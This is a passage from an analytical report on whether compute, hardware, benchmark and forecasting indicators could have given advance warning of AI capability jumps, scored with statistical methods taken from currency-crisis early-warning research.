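The o1 episode is almost certainly a miss as well, although no training compute figure has been published for it. To score 2 in September 2024, a model would have needed about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20 times the estimate for GPT-4o. No model in the table had used that much even by the summer of 2025. A reasoning model may also need little extra training. The estimate for DeepSeek's R1, including the training of its base model, is 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18% more than the 3.4 × 10^24 estimated for DeepSeek-V3, which was released four weeks earlier. That difference is far too small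 to show up on a scale where the typical spread is a factor of 50. OpenAI may have used more compute than DeepSeek, but it would have had to use vastly more for o1 to stand out.

The other source of o1's gain, the computation it uses while answering, does not count as training compute. A separate indicator could track the number of tokens models write per answer. It would have risen sharply in September 2024, but only on the day o1-preview came out, too late to give advance warning.

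The compute used to train base models would not have helped anyone predict when the jump would come, because many developers already had large base models by 2024. This holds even if reinforcement learning works well only on a strong base model, which takes a great deal of compute to build.

### When the figures became known

All these scores use estimates that analysts made later. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" came out in May 2018, more than five years after AlexNet and two and a half years after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. It estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. Counting the operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and multiplying the speed of the two graphics cards by the training time, with an assumed efficiency of 33%, gave 5.0 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. A careful reader of the AlexNet paper could have made the same estimates in 2012, but would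 have had no published trend to compare them with.

GPT-3 was the first of the four jumps to come after a published trend in training compute, and that trend would have misled a forecaster. "AI and Compute" found that the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, ending with AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute. Continuing that growth from October 2017 gives nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2020, over a hundred times what GPT-3 used. A 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, found that the largest run of 2020, GPT-3's, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017. A forecaster using the best public data in 2020 would therefore have seen compute growth slow just as GPT-3 appeared.

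By the time of o1, the problem was that developers kept training compute secret. In Costa's audit, most closed systems had no compute estimate. Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses almost nothing, but it advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmarks. Using them in a backtest would be circular, because a surprisingly good score would raise the compute estimate, which would then appear to explain the score.

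Even full disclosure of training compute at release would give no lead time. Epoch AI generally adds major models to its database within two weeks of their release, so a warning based on the database would come shortly after the capability appeared. To get advance warning, an outsider needs to know about the training run ahead of time.

### Chips and data centres as earlier signals

Chip orders and data-centre construction might show a large training run months in advance, but how much they could have shown varies greatly across the four episodes.

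Training AlexNet took two graphics cards five or six days, too little computing to have shown up in any record of chip sales. AlphaGo needed far more computing, but Google already ran large data centres, and outsiders could not see what share of them DeepMind was using.

GPT-3 is the best case for this kind of signal. Epoch AI lists 10,000 chips for its training, about twice as many as for any earlier model with a known count. Someone who learned of a cluster that size while OpenAI was assembling it could have estimated the compute available. With the scaling law published in January 2020, they could also have estimated roughly how far the loss would fall. That would have been a useful forecast of scale, but it would not have indicated that the model could add.

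Before o1, hardware data gave a misleading signal. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An indicator based on faster growth in chip sales would have triggered in 2023 but not in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A backtest that allowed two years between a warning and a jump would count the 2023 warning as correct, but buyers that year were mostly reacting to the previous advance.

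Chip sales are also a loose guide to training compute. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that most computing for neural networks went into running finished models, and argued that the compute used for a single model mattered more than the size of the biggest data centre. Larger clusters are the main reason training runs have grown since 2018, but Epoch AI attributes only 40 to 48% of the growth to them. Most of the rest comes from longer training and better chips, which a count of chips doesn't measure.

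Data from a single supplier can cause false alarms. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. New capacity across all suppliers was doubling only every nine months. An analyst watching Broadcom alone could have mistaken a switch to more powerful chips for a sudden build-up.

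Hardware is probably more useful for setting an upper limit on the size of training runs. If no company has a cluster large enough for a run ten times the current record, outsiders can be fairly confident that nobody will finish one in the next few months. If such a cluster is under construction, they know that a much larger run will soon be possible. This would have been useful to know before GPT-3, but it would have made little difference before AlexNet or o1, whose developers got their gains mainly by using computing power differently.

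## Forecasts recorded before the outcome

Backtests of compute, benchmarks and ratings reconstruct what a forecaster could have concluded at the time. Since 2021, many people have also published numerical forecasts of AI progress, which show directly how people interpreted the indicators. These forecasts are easier to score than earlier remarks such as Coulom's guess that Go would take "maybe ten years".

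### A record set on the day of scoring

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was the knowledge test MMLU. Another was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's own group had released. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

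| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% | 11 points too low |

Both results fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark, and somewhat slower on a benchmark of resistance to deliberately altered images.

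Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but probably not the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit, and the June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025.

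The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, and Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been six points too high instead of 38 too low, and forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic about MATH.

Extrapolating from the few earlier scores would not have helped, because they were all low. One commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores on other new benchmarks had risen. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters could not have predicted Minerva's result from that history, but it would have justified much wider intervals.

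Forecasts made after Minerva were better. In July 2022, Steinhardt recorded his own predictions for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The median MMLU forecast on Metaculus was 83%, according to a commenter on Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their July median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

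### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what later happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
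| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. The four errors are related, since anyone who underrated language models in 2022 would probably have made all of them. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

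The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The success of the simple rules gives only limited support for extrapolating AI trends. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Participants also overestimated how quickly green hydrogen and carbon capture would advance. A rule that predicts no change would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark, and the published summary does not report results for the AI questions separately.

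### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest about where AI would be a year later. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed their median forecasts:

| Benchmark | Record at the time | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
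| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

These forecasters were much better calibrated than the Hypermind group of 2021. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result.

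Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that developers were optimising for this test, and that scores usually saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that scores did not get closer to 90%. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench because some never extrapolated the existing trend, and many expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

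The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath combines two opposite errors. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, whereas Epoch AI, which decided the final score, measured o3 at about 19%.

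Outcomes can change after scoring, too. The OSWorld result first stood at 66.3%, and the later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecasters' error.

The same people forecast benchmark results well but were less accurate about how AI would be used and how dangerous it would be. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. They also expected three leading developers to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

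### A jump that came late and a plateau that never came

Some forecasters expected much faster progress in 2025. ryan_greenblatt, writing for the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought it plausible that task horizons would reach eight hours by August. He based this on developers' plans to scale up reinforcement learning and on larger training runs. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. METR later revised that figure to three hours and 34 minutes, which reduces the gap to 1.2 doublings.

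He had called the scenario plausible, not likely, so this was not a failed central forecast. But anyone who acted on it would have prepared for a jump that did not come that summer. METR first published a horizon above eight hours in February 2026, about six months later.

In response, ryan_greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that pace gives a horizon of 15 to 24 hours by late November 2026, depending on which METR figure for GPT-5 is used. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra had by then reached about a working week, roughly 40 hours. METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster pace to around October 2025, about two months after ryan_greenblatt lowered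 his forecast.

A more pessimistic forecast about AI progress failed sooner. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted an S-curve whose inflection, or steepest point, had passed on 6 June 2025. At that date, leading models had horizons of a little under two hours. Because this type of curve reaches half its maximum at the inflection, the fit implied a ceiling of roughly three or four hours.

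The paper's data ended in November 2025. On 19 December, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR added a time horizon estimate of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Eleven days after the paper's date, it added an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates have wide intervals, but a horizon of about 40 hours by November is far too long to fit the curve.

Ge and his colleagues also fitted a second model, which multiplies separate S-curves for base models and for reasoning. It put the inflection point of the reasoning curve in June 2026, and its forecast began to fall below METR's exponential trend in early July. Horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November, so there was no sign of this slowdown either, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

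The simple S-curve had fitted the old data with a mean squared error one-twelfth that of METR's exponential. Ge and his colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself while METR fitted its logarithm. METR rejects such curves because their early part looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and his colleagues wanted mainly to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that past data alone could not rule out a plateau, but their own fit was at least as fragile.

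Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) more cautiously predicted that growth in horizons, then about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November, but the forecast also covers 2027.

### From 24 hours to more than 100

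On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was four hours and 49 minutes. She started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate because progress might have sped up.

Less than two months later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had just scored a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the central estimate literally, but noted that the model had at least once solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

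If the November figure of about 40 hours is right, her January median was 0.7 doublings too low and her March estimate was at least 1.3 doublings too high. Six more weeks of growth at the same pace would bring the horizon to only about 52 hours. These scores are provisional because the year is not over and METR's new tasks may not be equivalent to the old ones.

A mechanical forecast could have been better or worse than Cotra's, depending on the period used to fit the trend. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's release with the 207-day doubling time gives a time horizon of 18 hours at the end of 2026. The four-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had suggested for 2024 gives 47 hours. Cotra's median was between the two because she wasn't sure which trend to use, and the data available in January weren't enough to decide.

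Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to pure extrapolation. The index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted 169. It reached 174 in November, which at the old pace put it about four months or more ahead of her forecast.

Cotra had also named ten tasks and predicted whether AI would be able to do them by December. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed these predictions in August and concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, but none had organised a wedding. Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

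### When forecasts fail, and where they come from

Many of the largest errors came just before a sudden result from Minerva, o3 or Opus 4.6. This is partly true by definition, and people's tendency to overcorrect afterwards is more informative. The FrontierMath forecasts made after o3 were too high, and Cotra's March estimate probably was too. ryan_greenblatt made the opposite mistake after a year without the jump he had thought plausible. A single surprising model seems to be a poor guide to the following year's pace of progress.

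Cybench shows that forecasters can also miss by 20 points without one famous result to blame.

It is hard to tell whether the indicators led people to expect fast progress. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were not significantly more or less accurate. Their benchmark forecasts may have shaped their timelines, or the other way round. Epoch AI points out that a forecaster can expect rapid benchmark gains and still have long timelines, because benchmarks may be a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. Among the forecasters who explained their reasoning, Cotra relied mainly on trends and ryan_greenblatt on what developers were about to do.

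The AI Futures Project includes some of the best-known forecasters of rapid progress, but in August 2026 even the most aggressive version of its detailed model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up was already 1.7 times. They all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 only after this acceleration had begun, and cited METR's report as the biggest single reason.

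Some of them had also written *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to a rapid surge in capability. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is now five months ahead of that scenario. But Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% task horizons are more than 110 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work.

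## Hit rates, false alarms and statistical power with so few jumps

An indicator tested on the four jumps from AlexNet to o1 can score at most four hits. Economists who try to predict currency crises also have few events to learn from, though many more than four. Their methods for scoring alarms also work for AI indicators.

### Four measures of an alarm

*Leading indicators of currency crises*, by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, proposed tracking several economic series that tend to behave unusually before a currency crisis. When a series crosses its threshold, it signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

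The years 2012 to 2024 contain 52 quarters and all four AI jumps. Suppose an invented indicator gave these results:

| | Jump in the next quarter | No jump in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 hits | 5 false alarms |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 43 correct silences |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 3 of 4 jumps | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 5 of 48 quiet quarters | 10% |
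| Noise-to-signal ratio | false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate | 0.14 |
| Share of alarms that prove right | 3 of 8 alarms | 38% |

A useless indicator, which goes off equally often whether or not a jump is coming, has a noise-to-signal ratio of 1. This one does far better, yet most of its alarms are false, because there are twelve times as many quiet quarters as quarters before a jump. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms depends on how common jumps are:

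| Quarters before a jump, out of 52 | Share of alarms that prove right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 13 | 71% |
| 26 | 88% |

An analyst who tests an indicator on an unusually eventful period will overstate how much people should trust its alarms. An indicator with three hits in 52 quarters can raise no more than three false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 6%, if at least half of its alarms are to be right.

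The ranking of indicators also depends on whether the analyst counts hits by month or by crisis. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, did both for 28 countries. The real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a currency is after allowing for inflation, had the best noise-to-signal ratio. But it ranked only 15th by the share of crises with at least one alarm in the preceding two years. It signalled month after month before some crises, which produced many hits, but gave no signal before many others. For AI, counting by jump is more informative, since a second alarm before the same jump adds little. The analyst should still report the false-alarm rate, because an indicator that is always on would never miss a jump.

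### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more jumps and produces more false alarms, so the right level depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability of a jump, raising an alarm is worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, acting and not acting have equal expected harm when the probability of a jump is 20%. Someone who weighs the errors this way should act on any higher probability, even though up to four in five alarms at that level will be false. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, recommend setting the threshold this way, from the relative harm of the two errors alone, before estimating the model.

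Whether an indicator is useful also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the invented example, acting on every alarm prevents three misses but means responding to five false alarms. That is better than never acting if a miss is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than 43 times as bad, acting all the time is better still, because preventing the one remaining miss outweighs taking unnecessary precautions in 43 more quiet quarters. A government that considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a false alarm should therefore keep its safeguards in place permanently and ignore this indicator.

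Two organisations with the same data can therefore reasonably prefer different indicators. In *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles* (2009), Alessi and Detken rank indicators in a way that depends on how much a policymaker dislikes each type of error.

Kaminsky and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, without weighing the harm of a missed crisis against that of a false alarm. When crises are rare, this method tends to set a very high threshold that misses most of them. An AI indicator that went off once in 13 years, just before GPT-3, would have a perfect ratio of zero but a hit rate of only 25%.

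Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, encountered this problem when they backtested the method on the Asian crisis of 1997. They fitted it to data up to April 1995, because in April 1997 nobody could yet know whether a later signal would be followed by a crisis within 24 months. Then they checked its monthly crisis probabilities for May 1995 onwards, trying two thresholds:

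| | Alarm above 25% | Alarm above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis months with an alarm | 31 of 122 | 5 of 122 |
| Quiet months with an alarm | 52 of 338 | 1 of 338 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Share of alarms that proved right | 37% | 83% |

The higher threshold has a much better ratio but misses 96% of the pre-crisis months. At the lower threshold, a crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm, so the method was somewhat better than guessing. Berg and Pattillo still call its performance poor, because it missed most crises and most of its alarms were false.

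A common remedy is to set a minimum hit rate. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann pick the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises. With four AI jumps, an indicator would have to catch at least three.

Aldasoro and colleagues also show how erratic a hit rate is when there are few events. Britain had two banking crises in their data, in 1991 and 2007, so its hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Their indicator is how far credit has risen above its long-run trend, as a percentage of national income. Any threshold between nine and 11.5 points catches both crises, while one just above 11.5 misses 2007. Within that range, the British data give no reason to prefer one threshold to another except the number of false alarms. Aldasoro and colleagues were able to pool 42 countries and territories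 to get a steadier answer, but there is only one worldwide record of AI progress.

Fitting the threshold to a small sample also makes an indicator look better than it is. Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated indicators that were unrelated to the events. They measured usefulness as the reduction in loss from errors compared with always acting or never acting, whichever had the lower loss. The true usefulness was zero, but the best-fitting threshold gave 0.03 with 100 observations, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.0018 with 10,000. When they simulated informative indicators, thresholds set from the losses assigned to errors did better on new data, on average, than fitted thresholds, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

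Their approach requires a trustworthy probability, which an AI backtest can't yet supply. Three correct alarms out of eight are compatible with a true share of correct alarms anywhere from 9% to 76%. Even at 9%, acting on an alarm makes sense for someone who thinks a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. An indicator that nobody has shown to be reliable could therefore justify small precautions, such as an extra round of testing.

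### What four jumps can show

The usual formula for a confidence interval, which relies on a bell curve, doesn't work here because it gives an interval of zero width for four hits in four. An exact interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of hits. For four hits in four, the interval's lower limit is the true hit rate p at which that result would have a 2.5% probability. Solving p⁴ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 40%.

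| Result | Hit rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hits in 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| 4 hits in 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 15 hits in 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 17 hits in 17 | 100% | 80% to 100% |

Even if an indicator caught all four AI jumps, its true hit rate could be below 50%. It would need to catch 17 out of 17 jumps for the lower confidence limit on its hit rate to reach 80%.

Four jumps are too few to show even that an indicator's hit rate is above 50%. An indicator with a true rate of 50% would get all four right one time in 16, or 6%, so even a perfect score would fail the usual 5% test. If the true rate were 75%, we would need about 30 jumps for an 80% chance of showing that it was above 50%, which would take nearly a century at four jumps every 13 years.

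The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because there are many more quiet quarters. Five false alarms in 48 give an interval of about 3% to 23%. Showing that an indicator contains some information is also easier than showing that it is reliable. If the eight alarms in the invented example had been scattered at random over the 52 quarters, at least three would have come just before a jump only 0.9% of the time. That is strong evidence if the 52 quarters are independent.

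Live use does not always resolve the uncertainty, even with data from many countries. IMF staff began tracking several currency-crisis models in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reported that one model with a long forecast horizon had outperformed guesswork and the available alternatives, such as credit ratings. Two private-sector models with short horizons had generally done poorly. Results for the other long-horizon model were still inconclusive.

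### Neighbouring quarters and shared causes

Quarters are not independent because both the indicator and the outcome tend to persist. If an indicator measures growth in training compute over the past year, two consecutive quarterly readings share nine months of data. The outcome persists when a backtest accepts any alarm in the year before a jump, because each jump then makes an alarm correct in four consecutive quarters.

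Suppose an indicator is on for the whole year before each of AlphaGo, GPT-3 and o1, and off before AlexNet. Counting by quarter gives 12 hits out of 16, with an interval of 48% to 93%. Counting by jump gives three out of four, with an interval of 19% to 99%. The first interval is narrower because counting by quarter treats each year-long alarm as four separate hits.

Berg and Coke (2004), in *Autocorrelation-Corrected Standard Errors in Panel Probits*, measured how much autocorrelation matters in models that predict currency crises. They point out that a crisis 22 months away will be 21 months away a month later, so a model that fails to predict it one month will probably fail the next month too. They generated artificial data as persistent as real economic series and compared the standard errors from the usual method with the actual variation across 500 simulations. For the most persistent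 series, the true standard error was more than four times the reported one, so the data contained about as much information as one-sixteenth as many independent observations.

Berg and Pattillo's earlier backtest of the Asian crisis may have had this problem. They judged the results at the 25% threshold unlikely to be luck (p = 0.014), but their test treated 460 monthly observations as independent. If the true standard error were twice what the test assumed, the p-value would be about 0.22. The method also had some success at ranking countries by the severity of their crises in 1997, which is further evidence that it had predictive value. When Berg and Coke corrected a different model for the same problem, three of its five variables remained statistically significant.

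The invented AI indicator is just as sensitive to this. Suppose its eight alarms fall in five different years, three of which contain a jump. A random indicator would do at least as well 12% of the time when counting by year, compared with 0.9% when counting by quarter. Counting by year is probably too strict because it discards timing information, but the quarterly figure is clearly too generous.

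The four jumps may not be independent either. All four came from neural networks, and each built on earlier successes. Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and then co-wrote the 2014 paper on Go networks, and GPT-3 and o1 came from the same company. If the spread of neural networks caused the first two jumps and the growth of large language models caused the other two, an indicator that happened to track both trends would get four hits. The evidence would be closer to two hits out of two, for which the exact interval is 16% to 100%.

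### Planting an acceleration in simulated data

Researchers can simulate any number of test cases. Ho and colleagues did this to test their method of detecting faster progress on a capability index. In a typical set-up, they generated about 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks that became harder at a steady pace. Capability rose at a constant rate, with random noise, until a chosen date such as the start of 2027, when the rate doubled. They simulated each model's scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only those between 5% and 95%.

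They then estimated capability from these scores without using the true values, and fitted two joined lines to the estimates for the leading models. With moderate noise and a speed-up in all models, they typically detected a doubling after a delay of two to three months.

Noise affected the detection delay most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, and the method found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one, possibly because the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace, so rapidly improving models soon scored above 95% and dropped out of the data.

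The method's false positive rate averaged 38% (range 14% to 54%). At that average rate, an alarm can multiply the odds of an acceleration by at most about 2.6, even if the method never misses one. That would raise a 10% probability to no more than 23%. The 38% applies to a whole record, so it isn't comparable with the 10% quarterly false-alarm rate in the invented example.

The simulated data were also simpler than real data, with an acceleration that began on a single day and noise that followed a bell curve. Several of Ho and colleagues' checks suggest that real scores do not quite fit this pattern of noise. On the real record, the method gave a ratio of 1.95, just under its threshold of 2, so simulated detection rates are a poor guide to whether the method will raise an alarm in practice.

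### Trading speed for fewer false alarms

Checking an indicator repeatedly creates many chances for a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate each quarter has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over 52 quiet quarters, if the quarters are independent. Waiting for more data before raising each alarm reduces the problem but shortens the lead time.

Ho and colleagues call their own detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, which covers tests that analysts repeat as data arrive. One standard method, the cumulative sum, adds up small departures from the trend:

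S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.5)

Here x is the latest month's gain minus the usual gain, divided by the standard deviation of monthly gains. Subtracting 0.5 pulls S back towards zero in ordinary months, and an alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit. A run of months with slightly higher gains than usual can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single month stands out.

If the standard deviation of monthly gains equals the usual gain, doubling the pace raises the average x from 0 to 1.

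| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One month's x above 2.5 | 161 months | 15 months |
| Cumulative sum above 4 | about 336 months | 8 months |
| Cumulative sum above 5 | about 930 months | 10 months |

With a limit of 4, the cumulative sum is almost twice as fast as the single-month rule and raises about half as many false alarms. Raising the limit to 5 adds two months of delay but cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds. A decision-maker can decide how often a false alarm would be tolerable, perhaps once in ten or twenty years, then choose the limit that gives that rate and see how much delay it adds.

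These figures assume that monthly gains are independent and normally distributed, and that the earlier pace is known. In AI, gains come irregularly, with new models, and analysts have to estimate the earlier pace from a few years of data, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in practice. The method also detects accelerations only after they have begun, so it could not have warned of o1 in advance, though it could have shortened the delay afterward.

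### Finding more cases

Analysts can get more cases by counting smaller jumps. Edison identified more crises by defining a crisis as exchange-market pressure more than 2.5 standard deviations above average, where other researchers had used three. In AI, measurement error limits how small a jump analysts can usefully count. The uncertainty interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index spans almost nine points, or about a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace. Many apparent jumps equal to a year of progress would therefore be measurement noise, which no indicator can predict. If half the listed jumps were noise, an indicator with a true hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would appear to have a hit rate of only about 43%. Small jumps may also have different causes from large ones, so an indicator that predicts small jumps might not predict large ones.

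Treating each benchmark as a separate case gives a much larger sample, but the cases are not independent. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, and their single capability number predicts scores well on most of those with enough data. They also cite an analysis in which two underlying factors account for most of the variation between models. One is general ability, and the other separates models that are good at coding but weaker at images and mathematics. When a much better model comes out, scores rise on many benchmarks at once, so one correct warning would be counted as dozens of hits.

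A standard formula shows how little the extra benchmarks add:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between their outcomes. With 38 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.9. Adding more benchmarks could never raise it above two. A better approach is to calculate uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, with all their benchmarks together. Berg and Coke did the equivalent with countries, drawing each country's entire history as one unit. With only four episodes, though, the resulting interval would still be very rough.

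Separate fields such as speech recognition, translation and robotics would give more independent cases than a group of language benchmarks. They are still relevant because developers in all of them train models, so compute is available as an indicator. But neural networks transformed several of these fields within a few years of each other, so some of the cases would not be independent.

Researchers could also compare developers, as economists compare countries, and test whether an unusual rise in one company's compute comes before a jump in its own models' capabilities. This would provide quiet periods as well as jumps, so they could calculate a false-alarm rate. But rivals copy each other's methods, and most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute. Results from those that do might not apply to the rest. Edison faced a related selection problem because such studies usually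 included only countries that had experienced at least one crisis.

Jumps in other technologies have the most independent causes. The 20 robust discontinuities in AI Impacts' collection include explosives and superconductors, and the hit rate of an indicator that caught 15 of them would have an interval of 51% to 91%. But these technologies had no training compute or benchmark scores, so the collection could test only general rules, such as one that raises an alarm when investment in a field suddenly increases, and only where someone had recorded the investment. AI Impacts also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so an analyst would have to add a random sample of ordinary technologies to estimate the false-alarm rate.

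## Indicators chosen with knowledge of the outcome

The confidence intervals for hit rates are valid only if the analyst chose the indicator before looking at the jumps. Nobody can now do that for AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3 or o1. An analyst who knows what happened can pick the earlier neural-network result that best predicts AlexNet's error, the starting date that puts AlphaGo closest to the trend, or a compute threshold just low enough to include GPT-3. The analyst can sincerely defend each of these choices. Hindsight also affects which episodes are on the list, since they are there because people remember them.

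Selecting benchmark questions can also introduce hindsight. Kwa and colleagues point out that developers often build a benchmark from questions that current models get wrong, as with HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidate questions, a model always fails 500 and solves each of the others on half its attempts. The developers test it once and remove the 250 questions it gets right. The model scores zero on the remaining 750 by construction, but would get about 125 of them (17%) right on a second attempt. A backtest could record this as 17 points of progress even though the model hasn't changed.

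### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

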